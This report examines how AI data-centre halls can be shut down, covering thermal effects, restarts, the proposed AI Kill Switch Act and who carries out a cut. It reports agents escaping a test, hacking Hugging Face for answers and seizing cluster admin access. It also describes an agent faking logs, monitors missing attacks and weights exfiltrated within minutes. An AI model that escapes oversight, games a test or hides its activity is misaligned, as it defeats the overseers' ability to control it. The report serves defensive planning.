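*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per kelvin for eight GPUs together with their cold plates, pipes and water. In the hypothetical hall's racks, the capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, or 520 for eight. If all of that became heat in the equipment, the average temperature rise would be:

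520 J ÷ 12,000 J/K ≈ 0.04 K

The heat capacity is an estimate from manufacturers' data sheets, and it includes water that a chip's heat can't reach immediately. With the 300 J/K per chip used in the earlier cooling example, the rise would still be only about 0.2 K. The chips are already hotter than the metal and coolant around them, so after the cut they cool as their heat spreads. Nearby parts may warm slightly, but they can't become hotter than the chips were.

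Racks still running on their own batteries remain at risk. Eight GPUs and their share of the rack's other equipment draw about 14,400 watts, so their temperature would rise by about 1.2 K per second:

14,400 W ÷ 12,000 J/K = 1.2 K/s

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centres in orbit, concludes that hardware without cooling has to disconnect its power within a few seconds to protect its chips, because moving the work elsewhere would take too long.

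### Repeated power swings and a single cut

AI data centres are already wearing out some of their power equipment. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts for the Bloomberg article *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, and almost all of them said the physical strain was evident. Operators have had to replace some batteries within months or even weeks. Gas turbines have cracked, and cranks have broken off smaller gas engines.

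The GPUs in a training run calculate and pause together, so their power draw repeatedly rises and falls. Shannon Miller, who runs the power company Mainspring Energy, told Malik that half the load of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds. One swing every five seconds would be 17,280 a day. Mughees and colleagues describe a faster oscillation in Northern Virginia, which investigators traced to a single data-centre campus. It ran at about 14.7 cycles per second, or about 53,000 an hour.

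A hard cut adds one more drop in demand to those that running jobs already cause. According to the same review, demand can fall from nearly full power towards 20 to 25 per cent within seconds when a job saves a checkpoint or its GPUs wait for each other. A drop to zero is only about a quarter to a third larger. Malik's findings are therefore a reason to smooth out everyday demand, but they provide little evidence about the danger of an emergency shutdown.

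Sites that run on their own engines or turbines may be an exception. When the whole load disappears, their generators speed up more sharply because no large grid absorbs the excess power. Engineers normally design for this, but a turbine that already has cracks might not tolerate it as well. Malik doesn't report any failures from a deliberate shutdown.

### A safe restart

Careless restarts can cause damage that the cut did not. HPE, which makes liquid-cooled supercomputers, publishes detailed restart instructions. Combined with those of NVIDIA and several operators, they suggest this order for an AI hall:

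1. Find out why the power went off and fix the cause. HPE's *Recover from a Liquid Cooled Cabinet EPO Event* tells staff to do this before they clear the emergency state. After a micro-interruption shut down about half the machines in one part of an Italian supercomputer, CINECA's *Leonardo* notice said they would stay off until the supply was stable.
2. Inspect the equipment for leaks, burn marks, blown fuses and tripped breakers. If water has entered the racks, let them dry and have someone test them.
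3. Start the coolant pumps and check the flow. HPE's *Power On Compute Cabinets* requires the coolant distribution unit to be on and healthy before anyone closes the cabinet breakers. The coolant also has to stay above the dew point, the temperature at which moisture condenses from the air. NVIDIA's *CS8500 Switch System User Manual* includes the dew point among the settings to enter before powering up a liquid-cooled network switch.
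4. Bring back the management computers, the network and the storage. HPE's *System Power On Procedures* allows at least ten minutes for systems to initialise after the cabinets receive power, and requires the shared file systems to be available before the compute machines boot.
5. Switch on the compute racks in groups.
6. Check the links between GPUs, run health tests and verify the latest checkpoint before restarting any jobs.

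Switching racks on in groups limits their combined inrush current, the brief surge that power supplies draw while their capacitors charge. HPE's instructions omit this reason. The hypothetical hall has 3,072 supplies in its power shelves, and if they all started together, the surge could trip breakers that had just closed. Switching on eight racks every 30 seconds would spread out the surge and take less than four minutes.

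NVIDIA's startup sequence includes about nine minutes of waiting between switching on the power shelves and checking the compute trays. Many racks can go through it at once, so a healthy hall could in principle be ready within an hour, but in practice the checks take longer. After a campus power failure in April 2026, Purdue University's research computing centre kept some services closed the next day while engineers tested its clusters and storage (Purdue RCAC, 2026). One cluster came back about two hours after the others.

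Automatic restarts need special care after a shutdown prompted by an AI system's behaviour. In HPE's procedure, staff suspend a background service before clearing the emergency state. About five minutes after they restart that service, it automatically begins switching on the racks' equipment. NVIDIA's job recovery could then resume the same work from its last checkpoint. Staff would need to disable both automatic power-on and job recovery before the power returned, and keep them off until someone with authority had decided which jobs could run.

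### Whether fear of damage should delay a cut

*Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, McGlocklin's blog post for Schneider Electric, puts the price of an AI rack at $3 million or more. At that price, the hypothetical hall's 64 racks would be worth at least $192 million. If a hard cut ruined 1 per cent of that equipment, an assumed rate, replacing it would cost about $1.9 million. Lost work and a four-hour restart would add about $59,000.

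In a worse case, where the Los Alamos maintenance rate applied to the hall, 288 of its compute trays would need unscheduled work within a month. Most would probably need repair rather than replacement, but the repairs could keep part of the hall out of use for weeks.

These losses are a good reason to prefer an orderly shutdown when the software is trustworthy and nobody is in danger, but they don't justify delaying a cut when people are at risk, coolant is spraying onto live equipment, or the operator has lost control of the software. In a fire or a leak, waiting can also destroy more hardware than the cut would. If in doubt, staff could give the software a fixed time, perhaps two minutes, to save its work and then cut the power whether or not it has finished.

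The largest gap in the evidence concerns current hardware. No one seems to have published a test of cutting power to fully loaded liquid-cooled AI racks, restarting them and counting failures over the following months. Operators also do not publish how often racks leak after their coolant has stopped flowing and cooled. They could provide much of this information without new experiments by reporting, after each accidental outage, how many trays lost power, how many did not restart and how many failed within a month.

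## Who may order and carry out a shutdown: the proposed AI Kill Switch Act and the rules on site

No one in the US government has clear legal authority to shut down a data hall because of what an AI system is doing there. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down its system. The bill does not specify who must cut the power if the company's own commands fail. It could be a night-shift engineer who works for a different company and doesn't know about the order.

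### The incidents behind the bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking a difficult cybersecurity test on isolated virtual machines. They reached the internet through a shared internal server, which they also used to exchange messages, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. By 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the activity, and it began stopping the test runs the same day.

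It therefore took eight days to find the problem and less than one day to begin stopping it. A better off switch would have made little difference before anyone knew that something needed to be shut down. An OpenAI team had noticed some forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is one reason to have a shutdown switch outside the software. Anyone with that access can usually restart jobs that others have stopped, so software commands might not have stopped agents that tried to keep running. Nobody has reported that OpenAI had to cut any power.

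The sponsors also cite a June order in which the Commerce Department used export-control law to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut down both models worldwide. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The order shows that, if the company cooperates, the government can already stop an AI service quickly by ending access, without cutting the power.

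### What the bill would allow

The draft text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill's introduction, applies to a company that meets three conditions. It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system. It offers the system to others, for example as an online service. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update these definitions every year.

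The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
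- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement also lists throttling, which means deliberately slowing the service. In the draft, throttling is one of several milder measures the department must consider when writing the detailed rules, which would be due 90 days after the bill became law.

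A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the records of its activity. Abruptly cutting the power would lose any records still in memory, but leaving the storage on would help preserve the rest.

A company that broke the law could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. Even the larger fine alone might not persuade a company to comply if its system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

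The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. Separately, the company would have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The draft does not mention data centres, electricity or breakers, so a company could comply without knowing how to cut power to its machines. Its closest provision lets the department verify compliance through on-site inspection, among other methods. The German broadcaster DW describes the proposed switch as a set of technical processes that a company would disable or throttle, rather than a physical device.

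In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The dispute over the bill

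The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others. The testing exclusion is open to argument, because the draft defines one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The limit to systems offered to others is harder to dispute. OpenAI found that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part, but the main model was for internal use only.

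The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as a response to both incidents. Rep. Ted Lieu's office blamed the breach on GPT-5.6 Sol in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI's fuller account, in which the unreleased model played the main role, did not appear until August.

Speed is another weakness. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI, which received its alert on 19 July, could have waited until 3 August. The Secretary also could not act on a warning alone, because the draft requires a finding that an incident "has occurred". The draft mentions credible risk only as a factor the department must consider when deciding what companies have to be able to do, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter of the bill, described it as allowing action when a system poses a credible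 risk of catastrophe.

The power could also be misused, mainly because the draft defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly. Read literally, the definition could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, since nobody intended that goal. The research organisation RAND uses a narrower definition, which requires that human oversight has failed and that the consequences could be catastrophic. An administration wanting to punish a company could probably find an incident that met the draft's definition. The Secretary would also be the first to review the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

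The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. This could happen, for example, if an attacker gained control of the switch. The sabotage in California shows that physical buttons carry this risk, and a remote shutdown command could reach far more computers than one button does.

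The sponsors made their main case before these criticisms appeared, arguing that no law guarantees that companies can stop their most powerful models, and that the government needs a clear authority and process instead of an awkward use of export law. That is a good answer to part of the misuse objection, because the bill would require proportionality, a report to Congress and a route to court, whereas the June order had no procedure designed for the purpose. These safeguards don't fix the wide definition, which Congress could narrow without losing much.

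Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network responded to the worry that the bill would hold back American companies by saying that cars can go fast because they have brakes. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website argues that laws of this kind would hold companies accountable without stopping them from innovating.

Some supporters regard the bill as a minimum. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called it a step in the right direction and wanted more work on the danger of human extinction. Lieu accepts that federal AI rules could replace weaker state laws, but he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. California's governor issued an executive order in September to advance the state's own AI kill switch, so companies could eventually face shutdown orders from more than one authority.

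### From the order to the breaker

An order under the bill would go to the AI company, and nobody else would need to act if the company's commands worked. If they failed, the order would have to pass through several organisations before it reached someone who could open a breaker. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the general point that whoever controls a shutdown mechanism may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

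In a rented hall, the chain could look like this:

| Who | What they control | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The legal order | Where the system is running |
| AI company | The model and its software | Which building and racks it is using |
| Cloud provider | The servers, network and customer accounts | What the customer's software is doing |
| Building owner | The breakers, generators, UPS and cooling | Which customer's job is on which rack |
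| Shift engineer | The button and the breaker handles | Whether the order is genuine, and what the racks are running |

The chain is shorter when one company fills several of these roles. A company that trains its models in its own building can arrange a shutdown internally. Many AI companies instead rent computing power, or rent space, as CME did at Aurora.

The bill would cover only some of these organisations. A cloud provider that sold access to a large model and earned $500 million from it would itself be covered. A landlord that supplied only space, power and cooling would not be covered, and the draft gives the Secretary no explicit power to give it orders. The draft also does not protect the landlord from a lawsuit if another tenant loses work. The AI company could ask the landlord to cut power to racks that only it rents, but cutting power to the whole hall would affect every tenant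 in it.

The engineer often has no way to check what a rack is doing. Building staff see currents, temperatures and alarms, which look much the same whether the rack is training a model or answering customers' questions. The cloud provider's scheduling software tracks which machines a job is using, but it can move the job while someone is reading the list over the phone. Unless the provider can freeze the job in place, the engineer's safest choice is to turn off the whole hall. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader cuts do more collateral damage, which in this case would affect every other customer in the hall.

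An engineer also needs to know that the order is real, because anyone can telephone a control room and claim to be calling for the government. Someone could forge an order to shut down a competitor, or forge a cancellation to keep a dangerous system running. Calling back on a number agreed in advance is a simple defence, as long as the phone line does not depend on the network under suspicion. Requiring a second person to confirm the order would also help, though it would add some delay.

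These steps take far longer than cutting the power. If each of the four handovers in the table takes 15 minutes, including finding the right person and checking the message, the order reaches the engineer after an hour. The button then stops the racks in about a tenth of a second. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions the parties could settle beforehand to shorten the delay: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it has worked.

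### Rules, staffing and drills on site

Existing written rules for emergency shutoff deal mainly with fire, electric shock and water. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one such rule, PE-10, in its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. PE-10 requires an organisation to be able to shut off power to chosen equipment in an emergency, to put the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and to protect them from unauthorised use. It applies to systems where a security failure would do moderate or serious harm. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, has included PE-10 in its requirements for services at those levels, so some commercial cloud sites must also comply.

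PE-10 lets the organisation decide which equipment to cover, where to put the switches and whom to authorise. It sets no time limit and does not describe the situations in which staff should act. An operator could comply with a covered button and a short list of people authorised to press it.

The electrical code has a similar gap. Its exception for critical systems requires qualified staff who know how to disconnect the power, but doesn't give them the authority to decide. At least one university's policy lets anyone present press the button in an emergency if staff are absent. This makes sense when someone is being electrocuted, since waiting for permission could kill them. It would be a poor rule for a suspected AI emergency, because a visitor couldn't tell it from normal operation.

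An engineer who cut power because an AI system seemed dangerous would therefore rely on the employer's instructions, if there were any. AI companies and their landlords publish very little about such instructions. Without written authority, a sensible employee will hesitate before stopping equipment worth nearly $200 million on the basis of a phone call. In a one-page instruction, the employer could name the people whose orders the engineer must follow, list the cases in which the engineer may act alone, and promise that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake.

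Staffing affects how quickly power can be cut once someone has approved it. The Uptime Institute has recommended at least one or two qualified operators on site at all hours for data centres that need high availability. Two people could open the 32 distribution units in the hypothetical hall by hand in about four minutes. On a campus of 100 halls, ten engineers would need half an hour even with a button in every hall, if each hall took three minutes including the journey to the next one. A site that relies on remote monitoring at night would first have to wait for someone to drive there.

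Data centres regularly practise losing grid power, and the test succeeds if the computers stay on. Staff may therefore get very good at restoring power without ever practising how to cut it to everything at once. Drills in full shutdown could help.

Drilling the chain of command would cost almost nothing. The AI company could send a test order at three in the morning and time how long it took for an engineer to be at the right button with the order confirmed, without having to press it. The drill would also reveal wrong phone numbers, locked doors and people who thought the decision was someone else's. Operators could combine the measured time with the results of the electrical tests described earlier to estimate how long a complete shutdown would take.

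### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set its staff a deadline for pausing a training run or test that raises concern. Fortune (2026) reported in August that automated tools would alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the run or test. The pause could come up to an hour after detection.

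At OpenAI, the run stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. Stopping when uncertain is the most useful feature of OpenAI's rule, because people in emergencies often wait for more information while the problem grows, as CME did during the Aurora cooling failure.

False alarms are cheap enough to make such a rule practical. A pause that left the hypothetical hall idle for an hour would waste 4,608 GPU-hours, or about $14,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. One false alarm a week would cost about $720,000 a year, which is small compared with the price of the hall.

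Microsoft's guidance to customers on AI incidents sets a looser target. It calls for at least one way to contain the problem within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. Time spent deciding whether to declare an incident does not count toward the 60 minutes, so the real delay could be much longer than at OpenAI.

Both approaches depend on someone or something noticing the problem. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, which does not always accurately reflect what the model is doing. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from that incident, so they may do worse on a new kind of problem.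 Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and caught only eight every time.

The 30-minute rule also concerns software. OpenAI hopes to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the human delay but still send commands to the same computers. A site could add a physical step with its own deadline. For example, if responders could not confirm within ten minutes that the pause had worked, they would tell the engineer to cut the power. The order would arrive much faster if the engineer had received a warning when the first alarm sounded.

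### Brown University's analysis of cutting the power

Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere have examined whether the US government could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and legally today. They set out six steps, from the mildest response to the most drastic:

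| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect networks and cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
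| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the network | Internet companies and building operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

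Emergency buttons and rack breakers belong to step 4. Colgan and colleagues think that if the operator refuses to use them, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. They consider step 6 a weak backstop at best. The Virginia events support their view, and the emergency powers of firefighters and grid operators don't extend to a dangerous AI system.

This suggests that lawmakers would gain more by making step 4 faster than by giving someone the power to order step 6. They could, for example, let the Secretary send an order directly to the building's operator and protect the operator from lawsuits for obeying it. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it, and their criticism applies to the draft AI Kill Switch Act.

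The main example shows how the steps can fail together. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines.

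The AI Kill Switch Act would fit this case badly. The firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the agent, so it would fall outside the definition unless the department had widened that definition. The developer might be covered, but it would have nothing to switch off. The building's operator could stop the agent in seconds but would have no duty to do so.

Colgan and colleagues also warn against treating failures as independent accidents, because a capable system might deceive or threaten the people who could order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. A hardwired button helps if the computers are compromised, but it doesn't protect the person who has to decide whether to press it. That is a good reason to agree on the conditions for pressing it before anyone is under pressure.

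### Copies outside the hall

Turning off a hall stops only the computers inside it. Axios writes that there is "no single plug to pull", because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. Companies already run their main models in several data centres to keep the service available, so a copy elsewhere would keep working.

Running a copy of a model takes much less equipment than training the model did. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, occupy 500 gigabytes. Each compute tray in the hypothetical hall has four GPUs with about 186 gigabytes of memory each, or about 744 gigabytes in total, so any one of the hall's 1,152 trays could hold the model. Colgan and colleagues likewise argue that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the sites that could have trained it.

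Copying can also be quick. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 500 gigabytes would take:

500 × 8 ÷ 10 = 400 seconds

That is just under seven minutes, and a connection ten times as fast would take 40 seconds. A cut at the main breakers leaves the racks running on UPS batteries for about five minutes, which could be long enough for a model to send its weights out of the building. If staff suspect that a system is trying to escape, they should first unplug the hall's outside network connections, or cut the power after the UPS so that the computers stop at once. Unplugging the network is also easier to reverse if the suspicion is wrong.

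Cutting power locally is most useful when staff know where every copy of the system is. Colgan and colleagues describe a middle range of cases, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and cannot quickly be moved elsewhere. A large training run can fit that description, because it needs thousands of GPUs with fast links between them and few other sites could take it over. Even then, the latest checkpoint may survive in storage outside the hall, so keeping the run stopped requires control of that copy as well as the breakers.
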